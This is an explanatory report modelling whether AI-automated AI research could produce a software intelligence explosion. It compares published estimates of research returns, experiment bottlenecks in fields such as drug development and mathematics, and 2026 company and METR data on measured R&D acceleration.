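Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the loop with a simple example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. The two researchers need three months to write the next six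 papers, and four researchers then need 4.5 months to write the 18 after that.

Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the last. The second doubling then takes 1.5 months, and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Taken literally, this model implies that efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

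The law of motion gives the same condition. If AI has replaced all human researchers and inference compute is fixed, labour is proportional to software efficiency, A. If research effort is also proportional to labour, then:

growth rate of A = constant · A^λ · A^(−β) = constant · A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A if r = λ/β is above 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If λ is 0.75 and the first doubling takes three months, the fifth takes 1.5 months when β is 0.5 (r = 1.5) and six months when β is 1 (r = 0.75).

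The condition assumes that AI fully replaces people. While people still supply part of the labour, a 1% gain in efficiency raises total labour by less than 1%. At c = 0.01, the model laboratory has 4,500 AI researchers and 1,000 people, so a 1% gain adds only 0.82% to labour, and r has to exceed 1.22 for progress to accelerate. If AI supplied a fifth of the labour, r would have to exceed 5. A loop that is far too weak today could become self-sustaining as AI takes over more of the work, even if r stays the same.

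It also assumes that experiments never limit research, either because research needs only thinking or because better software makes experiments cheaper as fast as it makes AI labour cheaper.

### Central estimates and how they arise

Eth and Davidson lower their range for r from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2 for a world with fixed hardware, because past improvements came while researchers' computing power was growing. They consider an explosion fairly likely but say nobody can be confident either way.

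Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include experiments in the model. They combine labour with a fixed amount of experiment compute in a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, so only half of each percentage gain in labour reaches research effort. Their condition is λ(1−γ)/β > 1, where γ is the weight on experiments. They also call this ratio r, and their median is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They start from data on image recognition and adjust the figure five times:

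| Adjustment | Median r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

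Much of the result depends on the increases in the second and third rows. Without them, the other adjustments would bring r down to about 0.4. The increase for capability is based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, which are indirect evidence of how many extra copies a more capable AI researcher is worth.

The reduction from 4 to 3 may also be too small. If experiments had grown as fast as the research workforce, a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights would halve r at that step, and the final figure would be about 0.8. Davidson and Houlden make a smaller reduction because the number of near-frontier experiments has not grown and methods like fine-tuning need fewer large experiments.

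An r just above 1 accelerates progress only slightly. With their median values, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the one before. The initial jump in speed matters more. They assume that a 900-fold increase in research labour, as in the interviews with AI researchers, would immediately make software progress eight times as fast (their range is 2 to 32). They also attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute. Even without further acceleration, one year at that speed would therefore produce eight years of software progress, equivalent to four years of overall AI progress.

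Their simulations give about a 60% chance of more than three years of overall progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. They also put the chance that r is above 1 at about 60%, but the two 60% figures measure different things. With the same eightfold jump and r = 0.7, progress slows from the first day, yet the first year still brings about two years of overall progress, ignoring any limits to software.

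Training time could also slow the loop, since a new model can't do research until its training ends. Davidson and Houlden tested this by requiring training runs to become shorter as progress speeds up, which uses up some of the efficiency gains, and their results hardly changed. This result holds only if developers can keep shortening the runs. Ord adds that growth can be faster than exponential without heading towards infinity at a fixed date, so an r above 1 in a simplified model doesn't establish the most extreme outcome.

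### When AI can do only some of the tasks

Tadepalli replaces the assumption of full automation with a model in which AI gradually takes over research tasks. The tasks are complements, so a laboratory can't make up for neglecting one by doing more of another. Capability, α, is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency, ν, is the output of each unit of inference compute on those tasks. Both depend on the level of technology, A:

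1 − α = A^(−μ)

ν = constant · A^η

A 1% rise in A shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ% and raises efficiency by η%. In this model, AI never takes over every task, but the human share can get arbitrarily close to zero.

The next table shows the model's estimates of the laboratory's research effort, as a multiple of what its 1,000 people could do alone. The estimates assume an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks and no limit from experiments.

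| Tasks AI can do | AI labour worth 4,000 people | AI labour worth 40,000 people | AI labour worth 400,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.4 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| 90% | 5 | 35 | 147 |
| 99% | 5 | 41 | 395 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, a hundred times as much AI labour less than doubles research effort, because people still have to do the other half. Even unlimited AI labour would raise effort to only 5.9 times its original level. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which some tasks become cheap while the slow ones take up a growing share of the total cost and limit overall progress.

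Improving capability alone fails for a different reason. With AI labour worth 4,000 people, raising the share of tasks it can do from 90% to 99% adds nothing, because the laboratory already uses its 5,000 researcher-equivalents fully and the extra capability only spreads the same compute over more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers. Without those gains, the population stays fixed while ideas get harder to find, so the growth rate of research progress falls.

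To find the condition for lasting acceleration, we need to know how fast each limit rises. AI labour rises in proportion to A^η. The most that the laboratory could achieve with unlimited AI labour is:

maximum research effort = H / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here H is the number of people and σ is the elasticity between research tasks, which is separate from the elasticity between labour and experiments. Since 1−α equals A^(−μ), this maximum rises in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)). In the long run, research effort follows whichever limit rises more slowly. Duplication and idea difficulty then enter as before, giving one return for efficiency and one for capability:

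r_E = λη / β

r_C = λμ / ((1−σ)β)

Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns on capability and efficiency are both above 1. A high return on one can't compensate for a low return on the other. Full automation isn't necessary, as long as the human share of tasks shrinks fast enough.

### The data behind the two returns

For a period of steady growth, Tadepalli rewrites both returns as ratios of growth rates. The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff, which is the same r of 1.07 as before. Half the weight in the efficiency figure comes from the falling price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on a science exam, after removing gains from better hardware, and the other half comes from three studies of training efficiency.

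Prices fall much faster in Epoch AI's benchmark data. If c fell ninefold a year, as those data roughly imply, r_E would be about 2.6. But part of that fall depends on growing compute. Developers use more compute in training to get small models that need less compute to run, or use a large model to teach a small one. A laboratory with no additional chips could not keep doing this at the same rate, so the recent fall in prices overstates how fast c would fall inside the loop.

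Nobody has a full list of research tasks with a record of when AI became able to do each one, so Tadepalli estimates capability from task length. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half of the time. He assumes that AI can do all tasks shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The return on capability is then:

r_C = k · s · g_h / ((1−σ) · g_R)

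| Input | Baseline | Source |
|---|---|---|
| g_h, growth of the time horizon | 1.93 a year | METR, a doubling every 131 days since 2023 |
| s, share of that growth due to software | 0.46 | Whitfill and colleagues' split between software and compute |
| k, how quickly long tasks become rare | 1.31 | Human completion times on METR's tasks |
| σ, elasticity between research tasks | 0.61 | An Epoch AI model of AI automation |
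| g_R, growth of research staff | 0.86 a year | Staff numbers at AI companies |

With a k of 1.31, AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human work each time the horizon doubles. This gives an r_C of 3.45, far above the threshold.

This margin is uncertain because k is estimated from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. The longest took people 18.5 hours, whereas real research projects last months. Including tasks of one to four hours lowers k to 0.52 and r_C to about 1.4. If tasks also couldn't substitute for each other at all (σ = 0), r_C would be about 0.5. METR's tasks also have clearer goals than real research and are scored automatically.

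Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. In 49% of draws, both returns were above 1. In 37% only the capability return was, in 7% only the efficiency return was, and in the remaining 7% neither was. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. He chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, and other reasonable ranges would give a different share.

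The more robust result is that efficiency is the tighter limit, as it was in 80% of draws. At the baseline, a fall of about 6% in r_E would stop progress from accelerating indefinitely. Uncertainty about efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

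The data on the two sides of the ratio cover different periods. Tadepalli measures staff growth mostly since late 2022, but the price data cover only April 2024 to November 2025. The model also treats AI that surpasses the best people at a task as merely more efficient at it. An AI with far better research taste than any person might speed up research in ways the model can't represent.

### Adding experiments to the loop

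The largest omission in Tadepalli's model is compute for experiments, so his 49% applies to whether AI labour could keep the loop going if experiments were never scarce.

Including experiments in the model makes the condition stricter unless labour can easily replace them. Let x again be the percentage by which a 1% gain in efficiency raises the effective supply of experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments is below 1, experiments limit research effort to a ceiling that rises in proportion to A^x, so progress can keep accelerating only if λx/β is also above 1.

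At Tadepalli's baseline, with A measured by how efficiently models run, λ/β is 1.07. Passing would then require x to exceed 0.93, so almost every gain in the efficiency of running AI researchers would also have to make useful experiments cheaper. At Ho and Whitfill's higher estimate of 1.89 for language models, x would only have to exceed 0.53. No value of r is high enough if x is 0.

| Elasticity between labour and experiments | Condition for lasting acceleration with full automation |
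|---|---|
| Below 1 | r > 1 and r · x > 1 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | r · (1−γ + γx) > 1 |
| Above 1 | r > 1 or r · x > 1 |

In this table, r is λ/β, before any reduction for fixed experiments. r would have to exceed 2 under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights and x = 0. Tadepalli's baseline is far below 2, while his upper estimate of 2.52 is above it.

Growth in experiment compute also affects how we estimate r from the past. If extra experiments caused some of the historical progress, researchers caused less of it. Using Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI measure, which counts both researchers and experiments, lowers Tadepalli's r_E from 1.07 to 0.80. A modeller who accepts that experiments matter therefore has to correct the historical estimate and also account for the fixed supply of experiments inside the loop.

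### Naam's sceptical calculation

In September 2026, Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, calculated from the best data then available that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On a scale where 1 is self-sustaining, that puts it at 0.1 to 0.2, well below the central estimates of both Tadepalli and Davidson and Houlden. Naam called the calibration tentative in a second article the following month. He still expects AI to progress very fast by the standards of other technologies.

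Every model here assumes that ideas get harder to find. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes a separate estimate by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that this is probably true of AI research. Increasing difficulty makes an intelligence explosion less likely, but rules it out only if the difficulty grows faster than the AI workforce can offset.

They do disagree about how much additional AI researchers contribute. Eth and Davidson's toy example assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers. Chan and colleagues assume a larger effect, where doubling the labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that experiments with large teams of agents show logarithmic returns or worse on hard problems. With logarithmic returns, a growing AI workforce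 can't keep up with ideas getting harder to find, so the loop must eventually slow down.

Those experiments mostly test how hard a problem a team can solve. Naam accepts that more agents can solve many separate problems faster. His evidence is therefore strong evidence against an explosion if software progress depends on a few conceptual breakthroughs, but much weaker if it comes from thousands of modest improvements that agents can find independently. The agents in the NanoGPT contests found many modest improvements but no fundamentally new methods, so progress on larger problems could still depend on either.

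Experiments are another source of disagreement. Naam points out that, per researcher, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. This suggests that activity by AI agents turns into finished research very slowly. But these figures don't measure r, because AI use started from a low base while people did most of the work, so total research labour grew far less than 124-fold, and the number of experiments doesn't measure their quality.

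Naam's evidence also challenges the high return on capability. On OpenAI's own research tasks, models working without help succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes, compared with several hours on METR's coding tasks. r_C depends on how fast this task length, the horizon, grows, not on its level. But the results for July 2026 were similar to the average for the first seven months of the year, whereas at the growth rate Tadepalli uses, the horizon would have roughly tripled over those months. With his other inputs, the horizon on real research has to double at least every 15 months to keep r_C above 1. Seven months of data are not enough to reject the faster trend, because OpenAI's staff may have given newer models harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

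The same historical growth rates can support either conclusion. The final table starts from Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI-based estimate of 0.96 and changes only the assumptions about the loop. That estimate already counts compute as a research input. The table assumes full automation and an elasticity of 1 between labour and experiments.

| Assumptions | Strength of the loop (1 = self-sustaining) |
|---|---|
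| Experiments get cheaper as fast as AI labour, and gains in capability count double | 1.92 |
| Experiments get cheaper as fast as AI labour | 0.96 |
| The supply of experiments stays fixed | 0.32 |
| The supply of experiments stays fixed, and λ for AI copies is half that for people | 0.16 |

The doubled capability figure follows Davidson and Houlden's adjustment. Halving λ only illustrates Naam's doubts about parallel agents, but combined with a fixed supply of experiments, it is enough to reach his range. More precise figures for past growth in efficiency and staff would raise or lower all four rows together, leaving the twelvefold gap between the top and bottom rows unchanged.

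## Fields where experiments are physical or hardly needed

In an AI company, each additional AI researcher takes chips away from experiments. If the model laboratory ran 9,000 instances at c = 0.01, the instances would use 90 of its 100 units of compute. Under Cobb-Douglas with equal exponents, its research effort would be no higher than with people alone. A drug company with 1,000 researchers could rent 9,000 instances and keep all its laboratories running. Its research effort would rise 3.2-fold under the same formula, or 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5.

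A drug company can't run more experiments just by buying more computers. It needs laboratories, animals and patients, and some of its trials last for years however many researchers analyse them. Pure mathematics needs almost no experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore predicts that AI will speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology more than particle physics or drug development.

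### Better machines and wider automation

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) offers a way to quantify these differences. (Charles Jones, who devised the law of motion, is a different economist.) Benjamin Jones describes research in any field as a set of tasks, all of which a laboratory has to complete. Machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, do some of the tasks, and people do the rest. The laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make the most progress, and uses a machine only where it gets more done per dollar than a person would.

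AI can raise the pace of progress by getting better at the tasks machines already do, or by taking over tasks from people. In the model, the immediate effect is:

speed-up = [s · q^(σ−1) · (1 − u(1−a))/a + u(1−s)]^(−1/(1−σ))

Machines initially do a fraction *a* of the tasks and account for a share *s* of spending. Their productivity then rises by a factor of *q*, and people keep only a fraction *u* of the tasks they used to do. The elasticity of substitution between research tasks, σ, is below 1. If σ is 0 and people keep all their tasks (*u* = 1), the formula becomes the partial-automation formula, with shares of spending in place of shares of working time.

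Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in American and OECD data, so Jones sets s to 1/3. His examples also assume that machines initially do half of the tasks and that σ is 0.5. If machines became infinitely productive at their current tasks but took over no new ones, research would speed up by a factor of (2/3)^−2, or 2.25. This overstates AI's effect, because much of the spending on machines goes on equipment and buildings that AI can't replace. If AI does only half of the machines' tasks, making it infinitely productive speeds up research by a factor of 1.44.

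The next table applies the formula to other combinations, with the same starting values.

| Share of people's tasks that AI takes over | Machine productivity unchanged | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| Half | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |

Making machines 100 times as productive doubles the pace of research, and so does automating 90% of people's tasks with machines no better than today's. Doing both raises the pace 59-fold. The pace can't rise tenfold until AI takes over slightly more than half of people's tasks, however good it is at them.

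Much smaller gains would still matter. Jones calculates that if productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards would increase about 50-fold over 150 years, instead of about 15-fold. But the higher rate would have to last, and the formula gives only the initial jump, which fades if ideas get harder to find.

The value of σ comes from earlier work by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, who estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a median of about 0.5. They used differences among the people in research teams, so the result may not apply to machines. Jones adds that statistical software doesn't seem to have sped up progress in economics nearly as much as it sped up calculation, though nobody has a good measure of that progress.

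To apply the model to a field, an estimator would list its research tasks and test whether AI can do each one reliably and for less than a person costs. A simple average of the results would be misleading. If AI is ten times as cost-effective as people at one task and equal to them at another, the simple average is 5.5, but the average the model uses is 2.3 when σ is 0.5.

### Drug trials

In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Benjamin Jones (2026) imagines that AI does half of the tasks in cancer research perfectly, instantly and for free. He calculates that the pace of progress would double. The formula in his paper gives a fourfold increase if those tasks also took half of the budget, because the laboratory spends the money it saves on the remaining tasks and does twice as much of that work.

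Which answer is closer depends on the remaining tasks. Money can pay for another technician or a second trial, but it can't make patients' diseases progress faster. For research that ends in long trials, the formula therefore predicts results earlier than they will arrive.

To design a cancer drug, researchers must identify a mutation, understand the protein it affects, and find a compound that disrupts the protein's role without serious side effects. They then test the compound in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, solved a hard problem early in this process. Jones calls it a huge achievement but doesn't expect it to speed up cancer drug discovery tenfold, because so many experimental steps remain.

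Suppose, for illustration, that developing a drug takes two years of thinking, two of laboratory work and six of trials. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, development takes 8.2 years instead of ten, a speed-up of 1.22 times. Even if the thinking were instant, development would still take eight years.

AI labour could help more by improving the choice of compounds. If the company starts trials of 20 compounds a year and one in ten succeeds, it gets two new drugs a year. Doubling the success rate would give it four without more patients. But the first extra drugs would arrive only after six years of trials, so a five-year forecast would show almost no gain, while a 20-year forecast could show a large one.

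Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is much more optimistic. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes his prediction that AI will compress 50–100 years of progress in biology into 5–10 years. In Jones's model, that tenfold pace requires AI to take over more than half of people's research tasks, which is doubtful if most of those tasks need a laboratory. Six-year trials are a further problem, because a century has time for 16 in a row, each building on the results of the last, while a decade has time for only one. For Amodei's prediction to come true, trials would have to become much shorter, or researchers would need a way to learn most of what trials teach without running them. Better simulations might provide one, as might early measurements that reliably predict whether a patient will recover.

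Rules also cause some delays. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine. The American regulator held a key meeting on the vaccine's emergency authorisation almost a month after the company announced its trial results, apparently in part because the agency has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. Governments can shorten such delays without scientific advances.

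To see what AI labour would change, an estimator could use records of past drug programmes to separate the time spent waiting for patients' results from the time spent planning, recruiting and analysing. More researchers, human or AI, can shorten only the second part. The estimator could also compare the success rates of compounds chosen with and without AI for the same disease. Early trials would give an answer sooner, but they mostly test safety, so a higher pass rate wouldn't show that the drugs work better.

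### Robotic laboratories

Experiments in chemistry and materials science are often much shorter, and robots can do some of them. In a robotic laboratory, machines mix, heat and measure samples while an AI system reads the results and chooses what to make next. Suppose each round of experiments takes two days, and people then need five days to interpret the results and plan the next round. The laboratory completes 52 rounds a year. If AI does this work ten times as fast, a round takes 2.5 days and the laboratory completes 146 a year, 2.8 times as many. The same tenfold speedup made the drug programme only 1.22 times as fast.

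Once planning is fast, robot time becomes scarce. Inference Magazine expects the number of experiments laboratories can run to be the most likely limit in research on medicine, chips and robotics. More AI labour can still improve the choice of samples, but a fixed number of robots limits how much it can add, much as fixed experiment compute does in AI research.

Unlike a drug company waiting for patients, though, a materials laboratory can buy more robots and run them side by side. With ten times the robots and ten times the labour, its research effort rises tenfold whatever σ is, and at λ = 0.75 the pace of progress rises 5.6-fold. Robots cost more than copies of a program, and they need space, materials and repairs. Such a laboratory's growth would therefore probably follow the growth in its robots more closely than that in its AI labour. Some tests would also stay slow, such as checking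 that a battery material lasts for years.

AI has already made candidate materials abundant. GNoME, another Google DeepMind program, was trained on known stable materials and then predicted about ten times as many new ones. As Jones points out, such a prediction is usually the beginning of research on a material. If a laboratory can test 1,000 candidates a year and 1% are useful, it finds ten useful materials whether its list has 10,000 entries or 100,000. The longer list helps only if AI can also identify which candidates to test first.

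A robotic laboratory can measure the value of AI labour more easily than a drug company can. It can tell whether it is short of labour or robots by checking whether robots often sit idle without instructions or planned experiments queue for robots. It could also vary the number of AI instances with the same robots, then count how many materials meet a specification set in advance. If each round takes a few days, this would take months rather than years.

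### Mathematics

Mathematicians don't need physical experiments, and a computer can check a proof written in a suitable language. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, is an example of how people and AI divided this work in 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the proof with Claude for about six weeks. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he steered the search towards certain approaches, while Claude proposed and developed the arguments. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

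Alpöge released the proof on November 20 as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. Within a day, the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematics library had confirmed that the code compiled and proved the right statement. Several independent programs also checked the logic.

Human understanding is now the scarce input, because people may take years to understand a proof that computers can check in a day. Alpöge doesn't yet understand every argument in the proof, and Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* notes that there is no conventional explanation for other mathematicians to read. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards its $1 million prize for the problem.

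This matters for progress because mathematicians value a famous proof partly for methods they can use elsewhere. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof is too long and too rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains such methods. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, drew on many ideas that people had already toyed with. To him, the proof of the full hypothesis looks different at first glance.

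An estimator therefore has to decide whether output means proved theorems or mathematics that people understand and can build on. AI can already do most of the work of proving theorems, so Benjamin Jones's model allows a very large acceleration under the first definition. Under the second, people still do a large share of the tasks. With the values in the table above, unlimited machine productivity raises the pace 225-fold if people keep a tenth of their tasks, but only ninefold if they keep half.

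A large release of results by OpenAI in October 2026 gives some idea of what additional AI labour can produce. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave a model about 4,000 open problems and that it wholly or partly solved 372 (9%). Of these, it fully solved 63% and proved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. The rest rely more on human readers to check them, and OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14.

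Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000. This understates the cost of progress because it leaves out the more than 3,600 problems the model failed on. If the failures used as much computing as the successes, the cost per result was about 11 times higher.

With ten times the AI labour, OpenAI could try 40,000 similar problems and expect about 3,700 results, assuming mathematicians could supply that many problems worth solving. Spending the additional labour on the problems the model failed to solve would probably yield less, because those are harder. Rerunning a random sample of the failures with ten times the computing would show how much less. The success rate also depends on the choice of problems, so any comparison needs to keep that choice the same. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%.

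Knowing which problems to try is valuable. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that older models could solve some of the problems from an earlier set of OpenAI results once people knew to ask. Running more copies of those models would have added little before anyone gave them the right problems.

### More papers or more progress

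*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv, the largest online archive of papers shared before peer review, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Growth rose from about 10% a year in the first period to about 40% a year in the second. Submissions to the artificial intelligence section rose more than sixfold in the last two years, while those to other sections doubled (The Insider, 2026).

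Part of this increase comes from dividing research into more papers. ArXiv's volunteer moderators see more thin papers on narrow topics and more studies split into several parts. A researcher who uses AI to turn one study into three papers triples the count without adding knowledge. The papers also make work for other people, as September's submissions led to almost 9,000 requests for help from arXiv's staff and moderators.

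On October 1, arXiv temporarily limited each submitter to two papers a month. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This suggests that a few very prolific people don't account for most of the growth, though they still could, because a joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it and co-authors can take turns uploading.

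Paper counts can mislead in opposite directions, depending on whether they are used to measure research output or research effort. The arXiv figures imply that output has been growing nearly four times as fast since 2024 if each paper counts as output. Some estimates of r for software instead use paper counts to measure effort, which makes returns look worse. If technology kept improving at the same rate while the number of papers grew nearly four times as fast, the calculated r would fall by almost three-quarters, even if nothing about research itself had changed.

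Judging papers by a fixed standard would avoid both errors. Experts could grade random samples from September 2024 and September 2026, with the dates removed, and record what share of each sample contains a result they would use in their own work. Multiplying each share by the number of that month's submissions would give a much better estimate of how much useful output has grown.

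## How the estimates compare with what laboratories report

AI companies can measure their output by a fixed standard because each new model takes many of the same tests as its predecessors. The Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into one score, so the points a company's best models gain each year roughly measure its pace of progress. In the autumn of 2026, such figures became available for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all of which use AI heavily in their own research. Modellers can check forecasts against these figures, but the figures imply different amounts of acceleration.

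### A doubled pace at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR analysed internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

According to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR had access to test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcounts, spending on agents, staff surveys and counts of code. It also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items and kept the most sensitive topics out of the interviews.

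On Anthropic's own version of the index, its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Unreleased models affect this estimate, since an earlier one without the latest of them was about 1.7. METR, whose overall judgement also draws on non-public evidence, puts the pace on well-specified tasks at around twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, and says it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

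METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the acceleration in October 2026 to Anthropic's use of AI, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The Indian Express reports that staff who used the most capable internal model considered themselves around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, staff had reported about half that with Claude Mythos 5. These answers came from interviews and informal Slack polls.

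METR saw no sign that algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would seriously limit progress in the next 12 months. It has low confidence in this view because its understanding of the possible limits changed several times as it learned more.

Outsiders can't examine the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that explaining what drives the speed-up would help others go faster too. He agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

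### Heavier use at OpenAI, little change at Google DeepMind

OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use AI than about what they gain from it. It counts agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of continuous work by an agent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work in mid-August. A Russian account, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), says the figure had risen to 5.7 per researcher per day by the time of OpenAI's November report. The median researcher's daily use, valued at customer prices, rose from about $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, and use at the 90th percentile rose from $7,000 to $23,000.

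OpenAI estimates that agents working alone completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The averages hide large differences between kinds of work:

| Task | Success rate of agents working alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
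| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

The company warns that the trend may partly reflect changes in which tasks staff hand over to AI. Its specialists said that people came up with most of the key ideas behind its recent Astra models, although one said an agent had suggested important ones.

OpenAI reports much less change in output than METR found at Anthropic. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% more than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year from late 2024 onwards.

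Google DeepMind's October report on its Gemini 4 Argon model found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). A Russian account, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), reports that the company surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists and tracked an index of 92 tests. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human editing. The share of code changes that staff handed entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

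The index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points per month after April 1, compared with 0.091 before. The recent rate is 1.3 times the earlier one, but the difference is not statistically significant.

| Company | Recent period | Comparison | Recent pace relative to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Since October 2025 | Its own earlier models | 1.9 |
| OpenAI | Since August 2025 | Epoch AI's trend since late 2024 | 1.17 |
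| Google DeepMind | Since April 2026 | Its own earlier models | 1.3, not significant |

### Why the three answers differ

Part of the difference comes from the choice of baseline. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, appeared. OpenAI's comparison begins after that change. If 14 points a year is 1.9 times the rate before April 2024, the older rate was about 7.4 points a year, and 16.4 points a year is 2.2 times as fast. A forecaster could report the same recent progress as an acceleration of 17% over the later baseline or 120% over the earlier one.

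The baseline also affects what the Anthropic figure means. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration occurred in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no such change that year, but their scores began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025. Anthropic might therefore have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. In that case, its doubled pace would reflect a new training method, and AI labour would have contributed much less than METR thinks.

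Reinforcement learning can raise scores this much. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese summary of figures from Anthropic's chief science officer, compares index scores with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. Measuring progress by loss would therefore show almost none between GPT-4o and o1.

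METR's view allows for this explanation in late 2025, but the two accounts predict different rates of improvement after that. A new training method would raise the rate once, and the scores would then climb steadily at the higher rate. If AI labour is the cause, the rate should keep rising as agents improve, unless some other limit intervenes. On nostalgebraist's reading, the public scores so far follow roughly straight lines on either side of the break, but they are few and noisy.

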